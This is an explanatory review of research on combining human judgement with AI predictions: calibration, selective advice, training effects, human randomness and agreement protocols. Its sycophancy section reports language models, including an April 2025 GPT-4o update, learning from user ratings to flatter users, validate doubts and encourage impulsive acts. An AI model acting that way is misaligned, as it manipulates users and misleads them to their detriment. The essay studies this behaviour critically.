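Here a and a′ are values of the AI's confidence that the card is red, and h and h′ are values of the player's confidence. In the example, red is 69% likely when the player leans towards black and 38% likely when the player leans towards red, so the error is 0.31. When the error is zero, at least one sensible strategy is also the best one.

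The remedy, called multicalibration, is to calibrate the AI's scores separately for each level of the person's confidence. The researchers collected data from 302 people who played the version with misleading cards. They sorted the rounds into four levels of player confidence, divided each level into five equal groups by the AI's score, and replaced the scores in each group with the actual share of red cards. In the example, a player who leaned towards black would now see a number closer to 69%. The correction uses the player's confidence to better estimate the contents of the pile, so it doesn't adjust the scores to what players like to hear.

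About 100 people then played each of four versions, three of which used the original, calibrated AI. The alignment error was 0.20 with the misleading cards, 0.06 with a fair sample of cards, and 0.10 with a sample biased in the opposite direction. When players' first guess was not the more common colour in the pile, they were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to that colour in the two well-aligned versions than in the one with misleading cards.

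This gap probably overstates what alignment can do. The versions also differed in the cards that players saw, and so in the kinds of mistake they made at first. The best score a sensible player could get was almost the same in every version, so the theoretical limit can't account for much of the gap. The fourth version gives a cleaner test, because it kept the misleading cards and changed only the AI's scores. The correction reduced the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and players ended on the better colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong in rounds where the first guess had been good and weak where it had been poor. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from finer groups or more data, which is plausible but untested. The correction would need updating if players began to state their confidence differently from the 302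 people who supplied the data.

### Learning when to give advice

A system can also learn when to give advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) studied predictions of how likely a criminal defendant was to commit another crime or fail to appear in court if released before trial. They first looked at an earlier experiment in which people made a prediction, saw an algorithm's, and could then revise their own. People's initial predictions were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those cases the algorithm's advice made their predictions less accurate.

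Noti and Chen trained a model on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without help. For each one, the model learned whether the algorithm's prediction had been closer than the person's to what the defendant actually did. It could then use the details of a new case, the person's first prediction and the algorithm's prediction to decide whether to show the advice. Everyone in the data had been free before trial, so the researchers knew how each case turned out, which nobody can know for defendants whom judges keep in jail.

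In the main experiment, 1,096 people each made predictions for 50 defendants. The table shows how often the decision to give or withhold advice was right, meaning that people saw the algorithm's prediction only when it was more accurate than their own. The linear score is 1 minus the average gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. The quadratic score squares each gap before averaging.

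| When people saw advice | Timing right | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| When the trained model chose | 74.1% | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Only when it was more accurate | 100% | 0.653 | 0.825 |

The trained model beat constant advice on both scores, though by much less on the quadratic one, where the algorithm alone still did better (0.801). The quadratic score is the better test of calibration, because the linear score rewards people for rounding small risks down to zero. People who always saw the advice had almost stopped doing this, because the algorithm never predicted zero. People given selective advice predicted zero 11% of the time, about as often as people who never saw the advice. They also missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms, compared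 with 42% under constant advice, although they raised far fewer false alarms.

People also adopted the advice more often when it was rare. They used the algorithm's exact number 73.5% of the time when the trained model chose when to show it, and 30.5% of the time when it always appeared. Better timing can't explain the whole difference, because people who saw advice at random times adopted it 68.3% of the time.

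Over the 50 cases, people's first predictions improved relative to the algorithm's, and the trained model showed its advice less often. Noti and Chen compare this to training wheels, but they found only a weak improvement when they measured the predictions against actual outcomes. There is no reason to show advice to someone who already gives the algorithm's answer, so the model would also show it less often if people merely learned to imitate the algorithm.

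### People who know they are training an AI

The people described so far, who supplied the data, were trying to get the answer right, but people who know that a system will learn from them may have other aims. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

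In the first of two experiments, 217 people responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, some from an AI and some from another person. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did. Rejecting one of these offers cost them at most 15 cents, because the bonus was 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round.

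Participants may have rejected unfair offers so that the AI would make them better offers later. To test this, the second experiment, with 339 people, included a group who were told that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and more often than people who had heard nothing about training.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) extended the work to five experiments. They invited people back for another session and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a habit. If they are right, training the AI changed how people made decisions, and a developer would be wrong to treat their later choices as a sample of "normal" behaviour.

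It isn't clear why people behaved this way. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool says that participants may not have been thinking about the future at all and that the set-up may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further experiments on this question, in which the AI would learn to respond to offers, including, for some participants, their own later offers. Someone who thought it through and wanted the most money would accept low offers, both to collect the money now and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected them anyway, which suggests that they were acting more on intuition than calculation. Their choices would also fit a deliberate decision to give up some money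 to teach the AI fairness.

These experiments show that people's choices while training an AI can differ from the choices they would otherwise make. They can't show that training makes people's data less accurate, because the ultimatum game has no correct answer. In their 2023 paper, Treiman and colleagues speculate that doctors might train a system to validate their own diagnoses. No participant in these studies did this, but a doctor who wants fewer interruptions has a motive to dismiss correct alerts.

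### Learning to flatter

Ratings can distort what a system learns even if nobody is trying to influence it, because people tend to prefer answers that take their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how 11 language models, including GPT-4o, responded to people who described something they had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one such case, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take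 their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

A forum's verdict comes from people with no stake in the dispute, but it can still be wrong. Newer models have replaced many of those the researchers tested, so the percentages may have changed.

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI replies with more critical ones. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, but a model trained on them would learn to flatter. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version felt about 25% more strongly that they had been in the right,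 and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

In April 2025, ChatGPT seems to have learned to flatter people partly from its users' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published guidelines, and whether users like it. An update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

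OpenAI believes the new reward, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment of several changes at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The company also noted that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes flattery worse.

User approval influenced the release as well as the training. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the good results with users. Measuring user approval can't detect a fault that users like.

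OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. It did not promise to stop learning from ratings, which it said are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help where people come to regret bad advice. It would help less where they never find out the advice was bad, for example when a friend stops calling and the user never learns it was because they didn't apologise.

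Outsiders still can't easily tell how much weight current systems give to users' approval. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a November 2026 commentary by Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, describes developers' safeguards as uneven and only partly transparent. It calls for validated measures of sycophancy before a model is released and independent monitoring afterwards.

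## Can human judgement add useful randomness to machine decisions?

A system that learns from its users' approval tends to move towards what they already believe. People might help it more by departing from its advice, even when they can't say why. Nicklas Berild Lundblad suggests a reason, which he calls speculative, in *Human judgment and artificial intelligence*, an issue of his newsletter, Unpredictable Patterns. He conjectures that judgement may be a kind of randomness that evolution has shaped to be more helpful in decisions, on average, than pure chance. If so, a steady supply of human judgement would help calibrate AI systems, and designers should preserve it.

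Lundblad takes the idea from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where vast artificial intelligences called Minds sometimes turn to humans for help. As he reads the novels, Minds that examine the same problem all reach the same answer. That answer may be a local maximum, which is better than any similar answer but worse than some very different one. Small improvements can't lead a Mind to the better answer, but a push in an odd direction might.

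Lundblad argues that the flaws in human randomness could be what makes it useful. He is answering the objection that a Mind that wants randomness could use a random number generator, and that people are notoriously bad at being random. Suppose an AI has settled on one of 100 plans, and five of the other 99 are better. A generator that picks one of the 99 finds a better plan about 5% of the time. Human randomness is more useful only if people's odd choices are among those five more often than that.

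Whether human judgement adds useful randomness depends on how well old habits fit a new problem. A reluctance to repeat oneself may once have been useful, for example when people gathering berries needed to avoid a bush they had just stripped. But the same reluctance might lead a loan officer to reject a sound application because the last three were approved. Lundblad acknowledges that evolution may also have given people their own kinds of error and injustice.

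The conjecture also conflates three effects of randomness. Randomness can lead decision-makers to try options whose results they would otherwise not see, make their choices hard for an opponent to predict, and keep many decisions from sharing the same error.

### Loans that nobody makes

Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose chance of default, according to its model, is below 15%. The model gives people with short credit histories a 30% chance, although only 10% of them would default. The bank rejects them all and never finds out whether they would have repaid, so retraining the model on the bank's loans can't correct the mistake. The model may still be perfectly calibrated on the loans that the bank did make. Such data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are visible only for the cases that received one kind of decision.

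Suppose that loan officers can override the model, and they approve 50 of the 1,000. Five of the 50 default, when the model predicted about 15. If the model were right, there would be five or fewer defaults less than once in 1,000 times, so the bank has discovered its mistake at the cost of five bad loans.

That conclusion holds only if the 50 resemble the other 950. If the officers picked the most promising applicants, the same five defaults could come from a group in which 30% would default. The officers' judgement of the 50 and the model's prediction for the group would then both be right. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) note in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that anyone who works with selective labels has to account for this kind of selection. Choosing the 50 by lottery avoids the problem, and approving every twentieth name on the list, which involves no chance, nearly does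 too.

Officers may be cheaper than a lottery. If the group really does default 30% of the time, 50 loans by lottery will produce about 15 bad ones, and officers who can spot the better risks will produce fewer. But they leave untested the applicants they distrust as much as the model does. It helps if the officers differ, so that one takes chances on the self-employed and another on recent graduates. (Where a bank assigns applications to officers by chance, researchers can also learn from the gap between the lenient and the strict.)

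Human habits might help with exploration. A random number generator needs about 25 picks on average to try each of nine options at least once, because it often repeats options, whereas a fixed rota needs only nine. Someone who dislikes repeating themselves may need fewer than 25, unless they also have favourites.

None of this works if the officers follow the model. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people kept making an AI's mistakes after it stopped assisting them. If officers learned from a model in the same way to distrust short credit histories, they would stop making the loans whose outcomes could correct the model.

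### Predicting what people do next

A bank that tests its own model has no opponent, but a tax office does. Anyone who can predict which returns it will audit can cheat safely. The standard laboratory version is repeated rock–paper–scissors, where any habit gives the other player an opening. Choosing each move at random with equal probability is the only strategy certain to prevent this, as *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* explains. (A forecaster may have to randomise for a similar reason, to stay calibrated against someone who can anticipate the forecasts.)

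People find it hard to produce random sequences. In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012) asked 20 students to produce two series of 300 digits from 1 to 9 in random order, one digit per second. They used one series from each student to predict the other. They scored every possible string of digits by how often it appeared in the first series, giving near matches less weight than exact ones. To predict the next digit in the second series, they took the digits just before it and chose the continuation with the best score.

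Using the previous seven digits, the researchers predicted the next one correctly 27% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. For the most predictable student, they were right 46% of the time. The patterns were also personal. Given two series from one student and one from another, the method could pick out the odd one up to 88% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation* (Schulz, Baier and colleagues, 2021), a later study of 115 people, found that personal patterns stayed the same over a week.

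People's choices are closer to random when there are only two options. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) compares language models' imaginary coin flips with earlier data from people. People start with heads about 80% of the time and switch sides on about 60% of flips, compared with 50% for a fair coin. The paper measures predictability by the average squared error of the best forecasts of the next flip, which is 0.25 for a fair coin and slightly above 0.24 for people. A forecaster who always gave a 60% chance of a switch would have roughly the same error on people's flips.

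Most of the language models were easier to predict than people. Over 94% of their coin-flip sequences began with heads, and they switched between heads and tails even more often than people do. When asked for a single flip, Llama 3 answered heads all 660 times at ordinary settings.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 gave 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) described 448 random processes to a range of models and asked for one outcome at a time, 100 times per process. It then tested whether the 100 answers could pass for real draws from the process. No model passed on more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed on about 15% and Claude Sonnet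 4.6 on about 5%.

Models can easily get random numbers without people, though. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), strong models produce fairly good random numbers when they can run code or work through a generator's algorithm step by step. This adds too much overhead, according to the paper, for a system that needs random numbers constantly. A developer could avoid most of that overhead by drawing the numbers outside the model and putting them in the prompt.

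Human habits are a disadvantage against a machine that learns. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 52 students played 300 rounds for money. Most of them faced a program that combined five simple models, which predicted the next move from the last one, two, three, four and five moves respectively. In each round the program followed whichever model had done best over the previous five rounds, so it could adapt when a player changed tactics. This program and a version with ten models beat more than 95% of the players. The worst result for a player was 47 wins to the program's 198.

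*Characterizing human random-sequence generation* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021) seems to contradict this. Its participants also played against a computer that looked for patterns. The researchers measured randomness by how much a file-compression method could shorten each person's sequence of moves, since repeated patterns compress well. During the game, people's sequences were on average statistically indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers, but only 7 of 99 people won. Telling players that they had to be random to win made no difference.

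The compression test was lenient because it compared the average of about 50 people with the range that covers 95% of single random sequences. The average of 50 truly random sequences would fall in a much narrower range. The test also measured each player's moves in isolation. If a player always chooses whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move, their moves will look random whenever the opponent's do, but the opponent can predict every one. The computer in this study did use the outcome of each round as well as the moves.

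Still, people were more random during the game than when Wong and colleagues asked them to be random before or after it. Competition with another person may have a similar effect. Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, analysed 108 matches among nine players. A few of the players' sequences were more complex than any that people had produced against a random computer. When one player tended to counter the other's most frequent recent move, the other's later moves became more evenly spread. With only nine players the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that an opponent who adapts can get people to break their habits.

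Some researchers think that psychologists have exaggerated those habits. *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* argues that how biased people look depends largely on the measure, and that on some measures they closely resemble a random process. Even so, a random number generator can produce unpredictable choices at least as well as a person, with very little computation, so an AI system that has to outwit an opponent would gain nothing by asking a person for them.

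### Many decisions with the same mistake

Lundblad's Minds need help because they all reach the same answer, and today's language models show some signs of this. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports tests of models that had been through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, they favoured 7 in 28 of 33 tests. Their favourites varied more for numbers from 1 to 100. In all 15 possible comparisons of a model before and after instruction tuning, its choices were less evenly spread afterwards. Favouring the same number is harmless in itself, and it doesn't prove that models make the same mistakes in decisions that matter.

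When institutions use the same model, they can all make the same mistake about the same person. Suppose ten banks use a model that wrongly rejects a good applicant. All ten turn her down. If officers at each bank independently approve 10% of rejected applicants by lot, she has a 65% chance of getting at least one loan (1 − 0.9^10). But a rejected applicant who won't repay has the same chance. Randomness keeps the errors from all falling on the same people, but it doesn't make them rarer.

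Random changes make errors rarer only if somebody notices which ones worked. That can happen quickly in a group, but there machines have helped people rather than the reverse. In 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis found that adding a few bots that behaved randomly improved coordination among people in a network. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that very simple agents can change how human groups behave.

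A small example shows how noise can help. Four players, A to D, stand in a line, and each must choose red or green so as to differ from their neighbours. They have chosen red, green, green, red. B and C clash, but if either switches, they will clash with their other neighbour instead, so players who move only when it helps them will stay put. Now suppose D is a bot that switches to green at random, without knowing the solution. This briefly adds a second clash, but C now clashes with both neighbours and changes to red. The line becomes red, green, red, green, with no clashes.

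Plain noise was enough for this, without evolution. But in a coordination game, the players can see a clash immediately, and any pattern without clashes is correct. A diagnosis has one right answer, and the doctor may not learn it for weeks. If a system is right about 80% of patients on a yes-or-no question, reversing its answers at random will be wrong 80% of the time.

People who correct shared errors must therefore be doing something other than adding noise, and there is evidence that people sometimes do correct them. Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, studied 500 chest X-rays that eight leading algorithms had checked for atelectasis, a collapse of all or part of a lung. Overall, the three radiologists they tested did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms labelled the same 148 patients as ill, and the radiologists correctly cleared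 some of them.

### Replacing people with chance

A radiologist who clears enough patients flagged by a machine will be right about some of them by chance. Replacing people's overrides with random ones, at the same rate and on similar cases, tests whether people contribute more than chance. If people do better than the random overrides, they are adding information about the cases.

The rates that Alur and colleagues published allow this comparison for the 148 patients, 106 with the condition and 42 without. In the table, "by chance" means clearing the same number of patients at random.

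| Radiologist | Patients cleared | Correctly cleared | Correctly cleared by chance | Right on all 148 | Right on all 148 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 18 | 10 | 107 | 91 |
| 2 | 49 | 20 | 14 | 97 | 85 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 107 | 100 |

All three radiologists did better than chance. But the algorithms, which diagnosed every patient as ill, were right about 106 of them, so letting a radiologist overrule the algorithms would have either gained one correct diagnosis or lost nine.

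The radiologists' opinions are more useful as a way to adjust probabilities. The algorithms' labels can't separate these patients, so each has the group's 72% chance of being ill. Among those whom the first radiologist cleared, the chance was 49%, and among the rest it was 79%. Alur and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take a group of cases that no algorithm of a given kind can tell apart. Let Y be the outcome and Ŷ the person's prediction. Compared with any of those algorithms, a simple formula that uses Ŷ lowers the average squared error by at least

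4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)²

where Cov is the covariance within the group, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. For the first radiologist it is about 0.055, which guarantees an improvement of 0.012. The actual improvement on the best single probability for the whole group is about 0.016, from 0.203 to 0.187.

(There is one weakness in the data. The "correct" answer for each X-ray was the majority vote of five other radiologists who saw the same image. If radiologists share a habit that the algorithms lack, it counts here as expertise.)

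An earlier test matched the cases more closely and used the patients' later outcomes. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examined doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Hospitals often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score for this decision, which adds up points for nine characteristics such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers tested whether the doctors knew anything useful beyond those nine characteristics.

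The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine characteristics and randomly swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. A swap can't change how many patients the doctors admitted. If the doctors had no further information, it should change how often they were right only by chance. The test's hypothesis is that, among patients with the same nine characteristics, the doctor's decision and the outcome are independent. The researchers made 1,000 shuffled copies of the record and counted how many had as few errors as the original.

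With 1,000 pairs, none did. A swap matters only when the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed the hospital. There were 44 such pairs, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. Choosing by coin flip would have been right in about 22.

Even so, the doctors were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% needed admission, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have missed hardly any more patients who needed admission. Comparing accuracy alone would have suggested that the doctors added nothing to the score.

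Some of the 42 may have counted as right because of the decision itself. Urgent treatment in hospital was taken as proof that a patient had needed admission, and a patient at home can't receive it. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist decides on treatment, and that they also counted patients who came back within 30 days. This reduces the problem but may not remove it. The test also shows only that doctors had information beyond the nine numbers. They might have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, for example, and a system that reads the whole medical record might find that too.

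Swapping decisions within pairs leaves part of Lundblad's conjecture untested. At the bank, officers might approve 8% of rejected applicants with short credit histories but only 2% of those who have defaulted before, or 5% overall. The bank could compare three policies:

- approve 5% of all rejected applicants by lot
- approve 8% of one group and 2% of the other by lot
- let the officers choose

If the officers do better than the two-rate lottery, they know something about individual applicants. If the two-rate lottery does better than the one-rate lottery, the pattern of the officers' choices is useful even without that knowledge, as the conjecture predicts. Neither study by Alur and colleagues made this second comparison. If the conjecture passed this test, the bank could program the two rates into a random number generator and would need the officers only to keep the rates up to date.

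### Information that changes no decision

A person can have information that a model lacks and still not change the decision. Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% chance of being ill, and a radiologist's opinion lowers it to 30%. If treating a sick patient and not treating a healthy one are equally valuable, the doctor should treat whenever the chance is above 50%, so the opinion changes the decision. If treating a sick patient is worth five times as much as not treating a healthy one, the threshold falls to about 17%, and the doctor should treat with or without the radiologist's opinion.

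Shah and colleagues call the missing quantity boundary regret. It is the value of the best action after hearing from the person, minus the value of the action that would have been taken using the model alone. In the example with equal values, not treating is right with probability 0.7 and treating with probability 0.3, so the boundary regret is 0.4. When treating is worth five times as much, the boundary regret is zero. They prove that the average boundary regret over everything the person might say equals the value of asking.

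The test used an algorithm that reads X-rays, five radiologists and five conditions, which gives 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When treating a sick patient and sparing a healthy one were valued equally, a radiologist's opinion tended to be worth more to the decision on X-rays where it improved the prediction more (a correlation of 0.48, averaged over the 25 combinations). When sparing a healthy patient was worth five times as much as treating a sick one, the same opinions had an estimated value of zero in 18 of the 25 combinations.

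The measure also helps to decide which cases people should review. With equal values and enough time to review 10% of the X-rays, choosing cases by expected boundary regret added about 8.8 correct decisions per 100 patients. Choosing those closest to the model's threshold added 7.4, and choosing those where the radiologist would add the most information added 4.6, hardly more than the 3.9 from choosing at random. These gains are unusually large because the algorithm was weak. Ten random reviews could add 3.9 correct decisions only if the algorithm was wrong about at least 39% of the patients reviewed. With a better algorithm, people would have fewer errors to correct, and the choice of cases would matter more.

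## Can repeated exchange guarantee calibrated agreement?

In theory, repeated exchange can guarantee calibrated agreement, provided each side's estimates stay calibrated even when grouped by what the other side has just said. The theory grew out of a simpler problem, in which a forecaster states the chance of rain every day and wants to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. This problem also explains the role of randomness in the theory.

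Any fixed forecasting rule can fail. For example, it might rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and stay dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so the calibration error would never fall below 0.5. Studying past mistakes doesn't help, because anyone who knows the rule and the record can work out the next forecast in advance.

Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, describe forecasting as a game against Nature, which Nature wins if the forecaster can't randomise. They proved that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated whatever the weather. Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published in 1998, seven years after the technical report.

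The simplest method comes from Foster and Hart's *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2022). The forecaster uses only round numbers, such as 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. For each one, the forecaster keeps a tally of the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number expected. If the forecaster has said 40% ten times and it rained on six of those days, the tally for 40% is +2, which means that forecast has been too low. If it rained on four of the ten days with a 50% forecast, that tally is −1, which means 50% has been too high.

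The forecaster now picks one of the two at random, with odds that make the tallies cancel out. Here that means 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, since 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0. Rain will either worsen the tally for 40% or improve the tally for 50%, and a dry day will do the reverse. On average the harm and the good almost balance, whatever the weather, so the tallies grow much more slowly than the number of days and the average error shrinks. A suitable pair of neighbours always exists unless some tally is exactly zero, in which case the forecaster can just use that number. (The tally for 0% can't be negative and the tally for 100% can't be positive, so somewhere between them the sign must change.)

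Hart's proof shows how this is possible. If the forecaster knew each day's chance of rain, announcing it would be enough to be calibrated. By a theorem of John von Neumann's, in a finite game where both players may randomise, the forecaster can do equally well without knowing the opponent's plan. Reducing the average error to 1/N takes about N³ days, which is 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for an error of one point.

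The forecaster only needs to choose randomly between two neighbouring numbers, which a random number generator can do. This choice adds no knowledge of the weather. Foster and Hart say "backcasting" would be a better name than "forecasting" because the method only repairs the calibration record. A good record is therefore weak evidence that a doctor or an AI system understands the thing being predicted.

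The guarantee fails if the outcome can depend on the number actually drawn. That could easily happen in a hospital, where a high forecast of sepsis leads to treatment that prevents it. Foster and Hart show that a looser kind of calibration, which blends nearly equal forecasts such as 69.9% and 70% instead of scoring them separately, can still be guaranteed in this case, without randomness.

### When a calibrated forecast is enough

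Foster and Hart give the example of a traveller who hears the weather forecast in an unfamiliar city. If the forecast is calibrated, the traveller can apply a personal rule without learning how the local forecasters talk. One traveller might take an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%, and a more cautious one when it is above 20%.

*Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) gives a limit on how much someone can lose by treating forecasts as true probabilities. If the value of every outcome is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the forecasts have a calibration error of ε, that person will do at most 2ε worse, on average, than someone with the best possible rule based on the forecast alone.

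When forecasts are uncalibrated, people have to learn to correct for them, and they may keep doing so after the correction is no longer needed. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose buying team had learned to order more than its old, uncalibrated forecasting model suggested. When a far more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the team adjusted.

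A calibrated forecast can guide a doctor to the best decisions based on the forecast alone, but she may do better by also using what she observes. Say a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of being ill, and 40 of them are. If she treats only patients whose chance is above 50%, she will treat nobody and be right about 60 patients, and no rule that uses only the forecast can do better. But she may notice that 50 of the patients look grey. If 35 of those are ill, compared with five of the other 50, she can treat only the grey patients and be right about 80, which is 20 more than if she had followed the forecast.

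### Aumann's theorem

The doctor could instead tell the model her estimate, and the model could revise its own. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two reasoners start from a common prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's estimates, then their estimates must be equal.

A common prior means that the doctor and the model assign the same probability to every combination of symptoms, test results and outcomes before either has information about the patient. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Intuitively, an estimate is itself evidence. If the model estimates 90% and the doctor still estimates 10% after hearing this, she must have seen strong evidence, and the model should revise its estimate.

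In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that reasoners of this kind can reach agreement just by trading estimates, provided the number of possible situations is finite. In 2005, Scott Aaronson showed that they reach approximate agreement quickly, however complicated the subject.

A doctor and a neural network don't have a common prior, though. Developers trained the network on a huge set of records, while the doctor learned from teachers and patients. Neither could list the probability of every combination, let alone update the whole list correctly.

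### Agreement from a track record

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption of a common prior with a track record of predictions and outcomes. Each day, a model and a person assess a new case. The model sends a probability based on its data, the person replies with their own, and they take turns until two successive probabilities are within some margin ε of each other. Neither shares any data. Both then learn the outcome before the next case begins.

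The condition is called conversation calibration. Among all cases in which the person said 40% and the model then replied 20% in a given round, about 20% should turn out positive. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round, and the person's replies must meet the same standard given the model's numbers.

The test looks back only one message. With ten possible numbers, that means checking 100 pairs in each round. Checking full histories would mean 100,000 possibilities after five messages, far too many to learn from. A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior would pass the test automatically, so the condition is weaker than the assumptions of Aumann's theorem.

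It's still enough to force agreement, because a calibrated reply that differs from the last message must also be better than it. If the person says 30%, the model replies 60%, and 60% of such cases do turn out positive, then the reply lowers the average squared error on those cases by (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09. In general, a round in which at least a share δ of all cases are still more than ε apart lowers the average squared error over all cases by at least about ε²δ. The error starts no higher than 1 and can't go below 0, so there can be at most about

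1 / (ε²δ)

such rounds. After that, all but a share δ of the cases have ended in agreement.

This meets the standard for mutual calibration, but the bounds are large. Agreement within 10 percentage points on 90% of cases could take up to 1,000 rounds of conversation, and agreement within 20 points on 80% of cases could take up to 125. The number of cases needed before the guarantee applies grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³). Leaving out a constant factor, that is a billion cases in the first example and about two million in the second. These are worst-case limits, and ordinary conversations might settle much sooner, but a clinic could not rely on the proof alone.

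Collina and colleagues give a procedure that can guarantee calibration on the model's side. It modifies any existing model so that it stays approximately conversation-calibrated with anyone, including a person who replies erratically. If only the model meets this condition, each of its replies is still about as accurate as the person's last number, or more accurate, but the person's next message can be less accurate again.

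In another version of the protocol, each side names the action it thinks best, such as a test or a treatment, so the person needn't send probabilities. The bound falls to about 1/(εδ) rounds.

### A conversation in numbers

An example adapted from *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows how numbers can carry information that neither side describes. A model has two test results, A and C, and a doctor has one observation, B. The chance that a patient is ill starts at 50%. A moves it up or down by 20 percentage points. B moves it by 15 points in a direction that depends on A, so B alone doesn't change the doctor's estimate. C moves it by 10 points in a direction that depends on both A and B.

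For one patient the exchange goes like this:

1. A points up, so the model says 70%. It can't use C yet because it doesn't know B.
2. The doctor can tell from the 70% that A points up. Given that, her observation points down, and she says 55%.
3. If her observation had pointed up, she would have said 85%. The model can therefore work out B, sees that C now points down, and says 45%.
4. The doctor has nothing to add and repeats 45%.

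The doctor and the model have agreed on the estimate they would have reached by pooling all their information. If they had exchanged only verdicts, the model's would have been "ill", and so would the doctor's, at 55%. Her verdict would have been the same whatever she had observed, so it would have given the model no information. They would have agreed immediately on the less likely answer. In the example, this happens for one patient in four.

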